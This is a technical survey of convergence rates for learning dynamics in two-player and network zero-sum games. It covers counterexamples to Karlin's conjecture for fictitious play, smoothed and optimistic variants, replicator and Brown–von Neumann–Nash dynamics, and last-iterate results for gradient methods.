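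Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is t^(−1/2) in every two-player zero-sum game. A simple argument suggests this rate. Each switch adds at most a constant to U. If the players then have to wait for a number of rounds proportional to U before the next switch, n switches take about n² rounds while U grows like n. The assumption about waiting can fail when a player has three or more actions, because another action may be almost level with the leader and the next switch can come much sooner.

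*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) uses this in a simple game. Player 2 pays player 1 one unit if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Player 1 therefore chooses the action player 2 has used most, and player 2 chooses the action player 1 has used least. U is the number of times player 2 has used its most frequent action minus the number of times player 1 has used its least frequent one.

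Suppose there are three actions, player 1 has used each equally often, and player 2 has used action 3 most often. The players then repeat the following cycle.

1. Player 1 stays on the third action for 3U rounds. Player 2 is free to choose any action at first, and uses the first two until its own counts are equal. U does not change.
2. Player 1's count for the third action is now 3U ahead, so player 2 avoids that action. Player 1 is indifferent between all three and joins player 2 on the first two.
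3. For the next 6U rounds they play a two-action game with a fresh start, in which switches come quickly at first. This adds an amount of order √U to U.
4. Player 1's counts are equal again, and the cycle restarts.

Each cycle takes about 9U rounds and adds about √U to U. U therefore grows at a rate of order 1/√U per round, so after t rounds U is of order t^(2/3) and φ has fallen like t^(−1/3). Nesting this cycle inside a game with four actions slows the rate to t^(−1/4), and in general the rate with n actions is t^(−1/n).

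The construction works only if the players break a long series of ties in whichever way slows them down most. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguished a strong conjecture, which covers every way of breaking ties, from a weak one, which covers only ties broken at random or by a fixed order. They refuted the strong version. Their simulations with random tie-breaking, on these games and on games with random payoffs, suggested that the weak version might hold.

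### Where the square root holds, and where it fails

*Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves the weak version for a class of games that includes Daskalakis and Pan's. Player 2 pays only when the actions match, and the amount is always positive but may depend on the action. If each player breaks ties by a fixed order, the players alternate between stretches of choosing the same action and stretches of choosing different ones. U rises by at most a constant over each pair of stretches, and the pair's length grows at least in proportion to U. Exploitability is therefore at most of order 1/√t, with a factor that depends on the largest payment but not on the number of actions. The paper also shows that fictitious play converges no faster than this when all payments are equal.

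Lazarsfeld and colleagues found a second class, rock-paper-scissors games with any number of actions arranged in a circle. Each action beats the one before it and loses to the one after it, by amounts that may vary round the circle. If both players start with the same strategy and use the same tie-breaking rule, whatever it is, then once U has risen above its starting value they always move to the next action in the circle. The waiting time is again proportional to U, and the rate is at least as good as t^(−1/2).

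*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the weak conjecture in July 2025. It gives a game with ten actions per player in which φ falls like t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. While the players cycle through one copy, their play raises the totals of a second copy and lowers those of the third. When the second copy catches up, they move to it, and they keep rotating through the three copies in this way forever.

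The slowdown occurs because the players keep returning to short runs, which they would never see again if they stayed in a single copy. On the kth visit overall, they move to the next copy and follow the path of ordinary rock-paper-scissors from about round 36k² to about round 144k². The visit lasts about 108k² rounds and adds about 8k to U. After k visits, U is about 4k² and the number of rounds is about 36k³, so φ is roughly 0.37·t^(−1/3). Cutting φ to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under Karlin's conjecture. Wang found the payoffs that link the copies by a brute-force search. The tenth action only sets the required starting totals in round 1, including small differences that prevent later ties.

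Abernethy and colleagues extended this in 2026 to their whole family of games with rate t^(−1/k). The game for each k has (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player.

| k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per player | 4 | 11 | 20 | 31 |
| φ after t rounds | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/3) | t^(−1/4) | t^(−1/5) |

Both players must begin with a particular action, and from then on each has a single best response in every round. The construction, which has been checked in the proof assistant Lean, shows that no positive exponent holds for all finite zero-sum games, even if the constant can depend on the game. There is also a seven-action game with rate t^(−1/3), so the numbers in the table are not the smallest possible.

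The question is still open for a fixed number n of actions, because Shapiro's bound has an exponent of about 1/(2n) and the exponent in the new games is about 1/√n. Researchers also don't know which features of a game guarantee a rate of t^(−1/2). Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) note in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that Karlin's conjecture is unresolved for games with random payoffs.

### How the recursive construction works

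All of these games are symmetric, so U is twice the highest total, which Abernethy and colleagues call the height. The construction starts with rock-paper-scissors, where play is divided into phases. Phase q has one run of each action, with lengths 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7, and raises the height by 1. After q phases the height is of order q and the time t is of order q², so U/t is of order t^(−1/2).

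Suppose the players could go through phases q to 2q − 1 and then return to the start of phase q + 1 without losing the height they had gained. This outer phase would take on the order of q² rounds and add on the order of q to the height. After q outer phases, the height would be of order q² and the time t of order q³. The ratio of height to time, and so φ, would be of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3).

The added actions make the players return in this way. One of them takes the lead exactly when the last phase ends. It earns an extra 1 against scissors and an extra −1 against paper, and each phase contains one more round of scissors than of paper, so its total extra payoff grows by 1 with each phase. With the right starting total, it trails throughout the excursion until the last phase ends. The players then use it once, which brings a reset action into the lead.

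The reset actions come in two groups of three. While the players use the first group, the totals of rock, paper, scissors and the detector all fall. While they use the second, these totals rise until rock, paper and scissors reach the new height with the differences needed to start phase q + 1. Only the differences between totals affect the next best response, so rock-paper-scissors restarts with shorter runs.

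The same payoffs must work for every reset, even though each reset must be longer than the one before. Abernethy and colleagues make the lengths of the runs polynomials in q, so that finitely many equations for the payoffs cover every outer phase. By symmetry, if playing reset action r lowers rock's total, playing rock raises r's total by the same amount. The payoffs must therefore repair the old totals during a reset and also keep the reset actions out of the lead during the next excursion.

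The enlarged game has all the properties of rock-paper-scissors that the argument used, once the phases begin with the reset instead of the excursion, so the step can be repeated. Going from k to k + 1 adds one detector and two groups of k + 1 reset actions, or 2k + 3 actions in all. The game starts with three actions and needs one more to set up the first round, so the total is 4, then 11, 20 and 31.

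### Zero-sum networks

Fictitious play in separate rounds still converges in zero-sum networks with more than two players, but the rate is not known. Ewerhart and Valkanova prove that it approaches the set of equilibria for any graph and any tie-breaking rule.

Their proof derives the result from the continuous-time one. Each late round advances the clock s only slightly, so over any fixed stretch of s the averages stay close to some continuous path. All continuous paths come close to the equilibria within the same waiting time, so by a theorem of Hofbauer and Sorin, the averages in separate rounds also converge to the set of equilibria.

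The argument gives no convergence rate because it doesn't track how the overshoots add up. Robinson's induction does not extend directly to networks, so Shapiro's bound is not available for them. The examples of slow convergence still apply to networks, since a two-player game is a network with a single edge.

The argument also bounds how far each player's average earnings fall short of what its best fixed action would have averaged. In each round, the best total available to player i rises by at least what player i earned in that round, because the action just used is still available. Each player's best total is therefore at least as large as its earnings so far. Summed over players, the differences equal U_t because all earnings cancel, so the average shortfall is at most φ(x_t) for every player. Ewerhart and Valkanova also conclude that the shortfall tends to zero, using a theorem of Monderer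 and co-authors.

### A consequence for mean-field games

Perrin and colleagues conjectured that fictitious play in rounds has the rate t^(−1/2) in monotone mean-field games too. The new matrices imply that this rate cannot hold for all such games.

Suppose a single large population plays a symmetric zero-sum game in random pairs, with payoff matrix A satisfying A_ab = −A_ba. Then F(x) = Ax. Because A is antisymmetric, z·Az = 0 for every direction z, so the game is monotone. Exploitability is the largest entry of Ax, which is half the value for two players who both use x. If two players start with the same action and always have a single best response, they keep identical records, and the population's record is the same as theirs. With the matrices of Abernethy and colleagues, the population's exploitability therefore falls only like t^(−1/k).

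In Perrin and colleagues' definition, the crowd affects rewards only through the states that people occupy. The example fits this definition if everyone starts in one state, the first move takes each person to a state named after an action, and the reward in state a is the entry of Aμ for a, where μ gives the shares of people in these states. The Lasry–Lions sum for two distributions μ and μ' is (μ − μ')·A(μ − μ'), which is zero, so the Lasry–Lions condition holds. If the initial policy counts as the first round, the process is the one that Abernethy and colleagues analyse. Wang's matrix is enough to disprove the conjectured rate.

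The deduction applies only when the monotonicity condition holds with equality. In games where the condition is strict, such as the beach-bar game, Q is negative and may offset the overshoots, which would fit the faster decline in the beach-bar experiment.

### Changing the step size

The obvious remedy is to change how far the players move in each round. Suppose that every average moves a fraction η of the way to its best response. The comparison at the start of this section then becomes

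φ(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η)φ(x_t) + η·Σ u_i(c_i, a_-i).

In rock-paper-scissors, a run lasts for a number of steps proportional to φ/η, where φ is the exploitability and η is the step size. φ falls by an amount of order φ² over the run, and the switch then adds an amount of order η. The two balance when φ is of order √η. Fictitious play has η = 1/t, so φ is again of order 1/√t. A smaller η lowers the level at which φ settles, but the players need proportionally more rounds to reach it. This rough calculation suggests that no schedule of step sizes fixed in advance does much better than 1/√t.

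Markakis and Santorinaios therefore choose each step size based on the game. Their "almost greedy" method computes both best responses and picks the step size between a small δ and 1 that minimizes φ. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, the first four step sizes are 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Each step covers a whole run and ends exactly where the next action becomes an equally good response. Exploitability goes from 2 to 2/3, 1/3, 2/9 and 1/6, so it falls like 1/t.

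The lower limit δ keeps the method from getting stuck at ties. If the best responses tie and the rule picks the old action again, any step in that direction raises φ, so a fully greedy method would choose a step of zero and stay there forever. A step of size δ breaks the tie but limits accuracy to order √δ. With δ = 0.0001, φ in rock-paper-scissors stalled just under 0.01, which agrees with the rough calculation above.

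In a random game with 50 actions per player, ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds to reach φ = 0.0001, and the almost greedy method took just over 4 seconds. Across random games with n actions, the almost greedy method's exploitability was roughly n/t. Markakis and Santorinaios state a theorem with a rate of 1/(κ_A·t), where κ_A is based on the ratio of the gap between a player's best and second-best actions to φ. Their proof uses κ_A as a lower bound on this ratio, but they define it as the ratio's largest value, and the ratio is close to zero near a tie. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the 1/t rate than the theorem is.

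Both players must use the same step size, which depends on both players' payoffs. A computer solving a game can do this, but the requirement makes the method less plausible as a description of how separate people learn.

### Softer and earlier responses

Another approach, stochastic fictitious play, removes the jump in the best response. Fudenberg and Kreps introduced it in 1993. Each player chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with each action's payoff. In a common version, the player maximises the payoff plus τ times the entropy of the strategy. Entropy measures how evenly the strategy spreads over actions, and τ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that the process converges in zero-sum games.

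But the point it converges to is usually not an equilibrium of the original game. A player with K actions gives up at most τ·ln K in payoff for the sake of entropy, so φ there is at most the sum of these losses over all players. With two players, three actions each and τ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.022. Smoothing by a fixed amount therefore avoids slow convergence but leaves a small permanent error in the current strategies.

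Having the players update in turn, as in Brown's original version, doesn't improve the rate in matching pennies. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all starting strategies in a certain range, the regret of the alternating version grows at least like √t in that game, however players break ties.

Optimistic fictitious play, in which each player counts the latest round twice, improves on ordinary fictitious play. The doubled round serves as a forecast, because if nobody switches, the record after the coming round will be the current record plus a repeat of the latest actions. Players respond to this forecast, so they can switch one round earlier. If their actions are also best responses to the actual new record, the total payoff in the bound on U_{t+1} − U_t is zero, and U does not grow. Unlike in ordinary fictitious play, U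 can also fall.

In rock-paper-scissors, with the same start and tie rule as in the table, optimistic players play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors and rock. All three totals are then zero, and the players repeat paper, scissors, rock forever. U never exceeds 2, so exploitability is at most 2/t, compared with 1.33/√t for ordinary fictitious play.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that U stays bounded in every zero-sum game with two actions per player whose only equilibrium has both players mixing. The convergence rate is then 1/t, as in continuous time, however ties are broken. They also ran experiments on two games with 15 actions per player, a generalised rock-paper-scissors and a game in which one player pays the other for matching. Over 10,000 rounds U stayed bounded in both, while it grew roughly like √t under ordinary fictitious play. Neither is one of the games built to make fictitious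 play slow, which the theorem does not cover either.

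## Other learning rules: averages, regularisation and excess payoffs

The bound dφ/ds ≤ −φ depends on players moving straight towards their best responses. Many learning rules shift probability gradually towards actions that do well, and under them φ can rise even in matching pennies. Convergence proofs for these rules use another quantity that falls, and bound φ in terms of it.

### Orbits under the replicator dynamic

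In the replicator dynamic, which comes from biology, the share of each action grows in proportion to its advantage over what the player currently earns:

dx_ia/dt = x_ia (F_ia(x) − F_i(x)·x_i).

Here x is current play, not a record of past play. The rule belongs to the follow-the-regularised-leader family, in which each player picks the strategy x_i that would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty h(x_i). Hadikhanloo and colleagues note that using the negative entropy, h(x_i) = Σ x_ia ln x_ia, gives the replicator dynamic.

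In matching pennies, with m_i the probability of heads minus that of tails, the equations become

dm_1/dt = (1 − m_1²)m_2 and dm_2/dt = −(1 − m_2²)m_1.

The product (1 − m_1²)(1 − m_2²) stays constant, so the players' strategies move round a closed loop. From m_1 = 0.6 and m_2 = 0, the product is 0.64. Exploitability |m_1| + |m_2| starts at 0.60, rises to 0.89 when |m_1| = |m_2| = 0.447, and falls back to 0.60. It repeats this rise and fall four times in every loop and never settles.

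The loops also occur outside the two-coin game. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that in zero-sum games and zero-sum networks almost every path returns infinitely often to any neighbourhood of its starting point, however small, even if each player uses a different penalty. No continuous function of the current strategies, including φ, can fall steadily along a path that keeps returning near its start.

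### Regret and average play

The proof therefore turns to the average strategies. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned than the player did:

Reg_i(t) = max over a of ∫F_ia(x(τ))dτ − ∫F_i(x(τ))·x_i(τ)dτ,

with both integrals running from 0 to t. Under the replicator dynamic we can read it off directly. Dividing the equation by x_ia shows that ln x_ia grows at rate F_ia − F_i·x_i, so the regret against action a is ln(x_ia(t)/x_ia(0)). A probability cannot exceed 1, and so regret never exceeds ln(1/x_ia(0)) for the action that was least likely at the start. For a player who starts by mixing K actions equally, that is ln K. Gao and Pavel (2020), in *Continuous-Time Convergence Rates in Potential and Monotone Games*, credit Mertikopoulos and co-authors with the general version, in which average regret falls like 1/t throughout the follow-the-regularised-leader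 family.

Bounded regret makes the average strategies x̄ approach equilibrium in a zero-sum network. Each F_i is a sum of terms A_ij x_j, one per neighbour, so the integral of F_i(x(τ)) is t·F_i(x̄). The best fixed action therefore earns t times the best payoff available against x̄. What the players actually earned adds up to zero, and so do their payoffs at x̄. Adding the regrets gives

Reg_1(t) + ... + Reg_N(t) = t·Σ max over a of F_ia(x̄) = t·φ(x̄).

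The exploitability of average play is total regret divided by time. The previous section used the same cancellation for fictitious play in rounds, but the identity holds for any learning rule.

In the example above, player 1 starts with heads probability 0.8 and player 2 with 0.5. Their regrets are at most ln 5 and ln 2, so φ(x̄) ≤ 2.30/t, or 0.023 at t = 100. Each time the players complete a loop, the probabilities return to their starting values and every regret is zero, so the average is exactly an equilibrium. The exploitability of current play is still 0.60 at those times.

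The identity also shows that total regret can't be negative in these games, a fact used below to analyse optimistic rules. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) extends this to networks of games that are strategically equivalent to zero-sum games.

### What survives in other games

In a general game, the same algebra leaves two corrections:

φ(x̄) = (total regret)/t + Σ [max F_i(x̄) − max (average of F_i)] + Σ [average of u_i − u_i(x̄)].

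The first correction is zero if each F_i is linear in the other players' strategies taken together, which is always true with two players. The second is zero if the payoffs have a constant sum. With three players, both conditions can fail at once.

Suppose players 1 and 2 each earn 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise, and both play heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds. Player 3 can bet that the coins differ, which pays 1 if they do and 0 otherwise, or decline and earn 0.4. Player 3 always declines and has no regret, because the bet would have lost every time. Players 1 and 2 earn 1 in every round, while always playing the same side would have earned them only 1/2 on average, so their regret is negative. But their average strategies are fair coins. Against two independent fair coins, the bet wins half the time, so player 3 could gain 0.1 by betting, and φ(x̄) is 0.1.

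Low regret does guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no player can gain by committing to one fixed action while the others play their parts of the combination drawn. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a coordinator who draws a combination and recommends to each player its part. Players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. If no player can gain more than ε by refusing, the distribution is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. By the definition of regret, the joint record of play is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium with ε equal to the largest average regret. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) calls this connection folklore and proves it for any number of players.

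Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak concept. Such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than an available alternative whatever the opponent does, which no Nash equilibrium uses. Suppose rock-paper-scissors pays 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and each action has a copy that always earns its user 0.1 less. If both players use the same inferior copy, chosen at random each time, each earns −0.1. Committing in advance to ordinary rock would earn (0 + 1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, and the other fixed actions do no better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

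In zero-sum networks, an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium yields an approximate Nash equilibrium. If we replace the average over time in the identity above with an average over the equilibrium distribution, the identity shows that the players' separate strategies have φ ≤ Nε. With two players, this is the result of MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, that an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium yields a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves a similar result for zero-sum networks that move between states, provided that in each state a single player controls which state comes next.

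### Smoothed best responses

Averaging is one way to stop the cycling. Another is smoothing, as in stochastic fictitious play, where players maximise F_i(x)·y_i − εh(y_i) for some fixed ε > 0. Write b_ε(x) for the result and let strategies follow dx/ds = b_ε(x) − x. Exploitability φ need not fall, but the regularised gap does:

φ_ε(x) = max over y of F(x)·(y − x) − ε(h(y) − h(x)),

where h now adds up the penalties of all players. With z = b_ε(x) − x, the envelope theorem gives

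dφ_ε/ds = −(F(x) − ε∇h(x))·z + zᵀDF(x)z.

The last term is at most zero in a monotone game. Since h is convex, ∇h(x)·z is at most h(b_ε) − h(x), so the bracketed term multiplied by z is at least φ_ε. Hence dφ_ε/ds ≤ −φ_ε. Hadikhanloo and colleagues use the same derivative to show that φ_ε falls and that the strategies converge to the single point where x = b_ε(x). The convexity of h adds the exponential rate.

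The two gaps differ by at most ε times R, the difference between the largest and smallest values of h, because that is the most the penalty terms can contribute. Therefore

φ(s) ≤ φ_ε(x(0))e^(−s) + εR.

With entropy, εR is the bound already given for stochastic fictitious play, the sum of ε ln K over the players.

Smoothing doesn't move the limit in matching pennies, because fair coins already maximise entropy. The limit shifts if heads–heads pays player 1 three units instead of one. Each player then shows heads with probability 1/3 at the equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed players settle at 0.346 and 0.323, where φ is 0.046, below the general bound εR of 0.139.

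To remove the error, players can let ε shrink over time. The derivative of φ_ε then gains a term of size at most R times the rate at which ε falls, so φ_ε + εR still cannot rise. Hadikhanloo and colleagues use this to prove convergence to the equilibria of the original game, which they believe is a new result. For monotone games, they assume that the slope of h is bounded. Entropy does not meet this condition, because its slope is unbounded as an action's probability goes to zero.

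When payoffs are linear, a follow-the-regularised-leader player maximises t·F_i(x̄)·y_i − h(y_i), which is the same as maximising F_i(x̄)·y_i − h(y_i)/t. The record x̄ therefore evolves as in smoothed fictitious play with ε = 1/t. In matching pennies, the payoff differences against the record also shrink like 1/t. Their ratio to ε keeps swinging, so current play keeps orbiting while the record settles.

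### Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

A rule that Brown and von Neumann proposed in 1950 makes current play converge without any smoothing. Let e_ia = F_ia − F_i·x_i be the excess payoff of action a, the amount by which it beats player i's current payoff, and let r_ia be e_ia if this is positive and zero otherwise. With S_i = Σ r_ia, the rule is

dx_i/ds = r_i − S_i x_i.

In a large population, this dynamic describes people who switch to each better-than-average action at a rate equal to its excess payoff. Unlike under the best-response dynamic, several actions can gain users at once, and people switch more slowly near equilibrium, where all the excesses are small.

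The quantity to follow is half the sum of the squared positive excess payoffs,

V = ½ Σ_i Σ_a r_ia².

It is zero exactly at equilibrium. The derivative of r_ia² is 2r_ia times the derivative of e_ia, including at zero, where the square has no corner. Write v_i for dx_i/ds. The excess e_ia changes at the rate of F_ia, minus (dF_i/ds)·x_i, minus F_i·v_i. Multiplying by r_ia and adding over actions, we get

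Σ_a r_ia (de_ia/ds) = (r_i − S_i x_i)·(dF_i/ds) − S_i F_i·v_i.

The first bracket is v_i itself. In the last term F_i·v_i = Σ r_ia(F_ia − F_i·x_i) = Σ r_ia², which is 2V_i if V_i is player i's part of V. Summing over players,

dV/ds = vᵀDF(x)v − 2 Σ S_i V_i.

The interaction term again has the players' actual velocity on both sides of DF, so monotonicity makes it non-positive. Hofbauer and Sandholm give this calculation for population games.

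A rate follows from two elementary inequalities. S_i² is at least Σ r_ia², so S_i ≥ √(2V_i). And for a given total V, the sum of the V_i^(3/2) is smallest when the players share V equally. Together they give

dV/ds ≤ −2√(2/N)·V^(3/2), and hence V(s) ≤ N/(2s²).

Player i's gain from deviating is its largest positive excess payoff, which is at most √(2V_i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these gains over all players, φ, is at most √(2N·V), so φ(s) ≤ N/s. This bound shrinks far more slowly than the e^(−s) of the best-response dynamic, because players move slowly when they have little to gain.

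Exploitability can rise even while V falls. In matching pennies at m_1 = 0 and m_2 = 0.5, only player 1 can gain by deviating, so player 1 moves towards heads. Player 2 can then gain too, and φ rises from 0.5 at an initial rate of 0.5, while V falls from 0.125 at an initial rate of 0.125. Since V never rises, φ can't exceed √(4 × 0.125) ≈ 0.71 at any later time.

### Why moving towards better payoffs is not enough

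Hofbauer and Sandholm explain where such functions come from. In the rules above, the rate at which people switch to an action depends on the vector of excess payoffs, and the Lyapunov function is built from a function whose gradient gives these rates. For the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, that function is ½Σr_a², whose gradient is r, and it gives V. For the best-response dynamic, it is the largest excess payoff, whose gradient puts all its weight on the best action. Summing the largest excess payoffs over players gives φ, so φ is the corresponding function for best responses.

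When no such function exists, a rule can cycle even though it always moves towards better payoffs. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct such a rule for standard rock-paper-scissors. People switch to above-average actions as before, but almost stop switching to an action when the action it beats is also doing well. The population stops changing only at equilibria, and whenever it moves, it moves in a direction that would raise the average payoff if each action's payoff stayed fixed (F·v > 0). From many starting points, it still ends up in a permanent cycle.

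Other rules need other functions. In Smith's rule, which comes from traffic research, people compare their own action with one alternative and switch at a rate equal to the difference. For a single population, the function that falls in monotone games is

Ψ = ½ Σ_a Σ_c x_a [F_c − F_a]_+²,

where [·]_+ replaces negative numbers with zero. The terms in which c is the best action already give φ² ≤ 2Ψ, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

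More learning rules converge in potential games. There F·v is the rate at which the potential P rises, so any rule that moves towards better payoffs and rests only at equilibria converges to equilibrium. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (Jeng and Martins, 2026) gives one Lyapunov function for all smooth rules of this kind, even when payoffs also depend on how the population has been changing, as with a toll that is higher when congestion is growing faster. The function combines the distance of the potential from its maximum with a measure of the gap between the current population and a smoothed version of its past. Neither part depends on which rule people use, so the function can be used without knowing the rule exactly.

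### Noise and sequential games

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, adapt the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule to two-player zero-sum games in which players see noisy payoffs. Even noise that averages zero biases the rule, because the rule uses only the positive part of each excess payoff. If an action's excess payoff is 0 and noise adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal chance, the positive part averages 0.05, so players drift towards an action that has no advantage.

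With steps of order t^(−2/3) in round t, Zhang and Stella prove that the expected V falls like t^(−2/3) until it reaches a floor proportional to σ, the bound on the noise's standard deviation. Since φ ≤ √(2N·V), φ falls like t^(−1/3) to a floor of order √σ. The t^(−1/3) rate fits the continuous rate of 1/s, because t steps of this size cover a time s of order t^(1/3). Their proof drops an error term of the order of the squared step, which alone would allow only t^(−4/9) for V. Without noise, this error also shrinks in proportion to V, because players move little near equilibrium, so the stated rate still holds.

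The paper then extends the rule to sequential games with hidden information, such as poker. Each player applies the rule separately in every situation they can distinguish, and multiplies the update by the probability that the opponent's play leads there. The function V becomes a sum over situations, weighted by the same probabilities. Because the game is zero-sum, the paper sets the interaction term to zero and derives dV/ds = −2ΣS·V, with one term per situation.

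That step leaves out the interaction between two decisions of the same player. Suppose a player can stop, for a payoff of 0, or continue and then pick A, for 1, or B, for −1. The opponent has no choices. If the player continues with probability 1/2 and picks A with probability 3/4, the formula gives −0.141 for the derivative of V, but the true value is −0.109. The values differ because the gain from continuing grows as the player learns to pick A. V still falls here, but the argument does not prove that it falls in every sequential game.

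The experiments are therefore the main evidence for sequential games. Zhang and Stella used neural networks to estimate payoffs, the strategy and the opponent's probabilities of reaching each situation, and added noise to the payoffs. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, their method was stable and at first lowered NashConv slightly faster than R-NaD, a leading method that adds a penalty and periodically resets its reference strategy. R-NaD was also stable. In rock-paper-scissors with one matchup worth 12 and the others 1, their method converged faster and more smoothly than a similar penalised method, though the baselines sometimes reached a lower final value.

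The methods differed more when the payoffs changed during learning. In one test, the large payoff moved from one matchup to another in stages of 1,250 or 2,500 steps. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, which uses only current payoffs and so has no outdated record or reference strategy to correct, recovered quickly each time. The penalised method adapted more slowly, and no single setting of its parameters did well throughout. In Kuhn poker with changing bet sizes, NashConv jumped for both methods after each large change, but it oscillated under R-NaD and stayed lower under the new method.

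### Gradient steps and the residual

Players who choose from a continuum often learn by gradient steps, each changing its choice in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. In matching pennies, a step of size η takes m_1 to m_1 + ηm_2 and m_2 to m_2 − ηm_1. This multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so with η = 0.1 the players spiral outwards, with the distance growing by 0.5% per round.

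The extragradient method fixes this by taking a trial step, evaluating payoffs there, and using those payoffs to step from the original point. The distance now changes by a factor of √(1 − η² + η⁴), a fall of 0.5% per round. Optimistic methods achieve much the same with one evaluation by forecasting the next payoffs, as optimistic fictitious play does. |m_1| + |m_2| still rises and falls on every turn of the spiral, so φ is a poor measure of progress from round to round.

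For monotone games with N players, recent proofs track the size of a projected gradient step. Let x⁺ be the feasible point closest to x + ρF(x), for a fixed ρ > 0, and let the residual be G = ‖x⁺ − x‖/ρ. It is zero exactly at equilibrium. If D is the largest distance between two profiles and B the largest length of F, then

φ(x) ≤ (D + ρB)·G.

This holds because x⁺ is the closest feasible point to x + ρF(x), so the vector from x⁺ to x + ρF(x) makes no acute angle with y − x⁺ for any feasible y. Therefore ρF(x)·(y − x⁺) ≤ (x⁺ − x)·(y − x⁺) ≤ ρGD. Replacing x⁺ with x in F(x)·(y − x⁺) adds at most ρGB. For concave payoffs, the players' gains are at most the maximum of F(x)·(y − x) over feasible y.

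With exact payoffs, the classical extragradient method reduces φ for current play at a rate of 1/√t. Anchored methods, which pull each step slightly back towards the starting point, achieve the optimal rate of 1/t.

Noise makes this much harder, because a player who sees one noisy payoff per round can't average out the noise without averaging strategies too. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, add noise to the anchored method. The pull towards the start has weight a/(t + a), for a constant a of at least 2, and the gradient steps shrink like t^(−3/4). They compare the noisy path with the path the same rule would follow without noise, and bound the distance between them at each round. The residual changes little between nearby points, so a bound on it for the noiseless path gives one for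 the noisy path.

The expected φ of current play is then of order t^(−1/4) at every round t. Two other 2026 analyses had reached this rate only for players who know in advance how many rounds they will play, and t^(−1/5) otherwise. Ignoring constants, bringing φ to 0.01 takes about 10^8 rounds at t^(−1/4) and 10^10 at t^(−1/5). Average play needs only about 10^4, since its error falls like 1/√t. Current play can also reach t^(−1/2), under a stronger assumption on the noise, by taking two payoff samples per round and combining them to reduce the noise. This requires payoffs at a profile other than the one in use, so it suits a computer solving a game better than people playing one.

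Gao and Pavel show that, in continuous time, mirror descent (the follow-the-regularised-leader rule for continuous choices) converges exponentially to an interior equilibrium if the game is monotone by a margin measured against the players' regularisation penalty. A version that gradually discounts old payoffs can converge even when monotonicity fails slightly.

### Movement, divergence and harmonic games

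For optimistic rules in zero-sum networks, regret can also be used to bound the exploitability of the strategies played in a single round. Each player's regret is at most a constant, plus a multiple of the other players' total squared movement between rounds, minus a multiple of the player's own. With small enough steps, summing over players bounds total regret by a constant minus a multiple of everyone's total squared movement. Total regret can't be negative, so the total squared movement must be finite. At least one of the first T rounds therefore has movement of order 1/√T or less, and the strategies in that round have exploitability of at most that order, but that round need not be the latest.

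*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) obtains an exponential convergence rate for the latest round in harmonic games, a class that includes games whose payoffs do not sum to a constant. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from every possible one-player switch add up to zero at every combination of actions, after weighting each action by a fixed positive number. In matching pennies, for example, the winner would lose 2 by switching and the loser would gain 2. Every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions is harmonic. Some games with many players that are not monotone are also harmonic, as are some whose equilibria do not form a convex set.

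The proof tracks the Bregman divergence from an equilibrium to current play, a measure of distance derived from the players' penalty. In matching pennies with the entropy penalty, the divergence from the fair-coin equilibrium is −½ ln[(1 − m_1²)(1 − m_2²)], which depends only on the product that the replicator dynamic keeps constant. Learning in continuous time conserves the divergence, while optimistic learning in discrete rounds shrinks it. After t rounds with step size η, the divergence is at most a constant times e^(−γη²t), where γ > 0 depends on the game. Since φ is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence, it is at most a constant times e^(−γη²t/2). The theorem needs a mild regularity condition on the game, which always holds for network games. Without optimism, the same rules move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic network games, and the divergence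 grew at such a rate in a three-player simulation.

An exponential rate with an unknown γ may still be very slow. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that earlier work showed that algorithms which retain all past regrets have no convergence rate for current play that holds across all games. The paper studies regret matching, the rule behind the strongest poker programs. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. Its classical guarantee covers only average play, and current strategies can fail to converge even when each player has only three actions.

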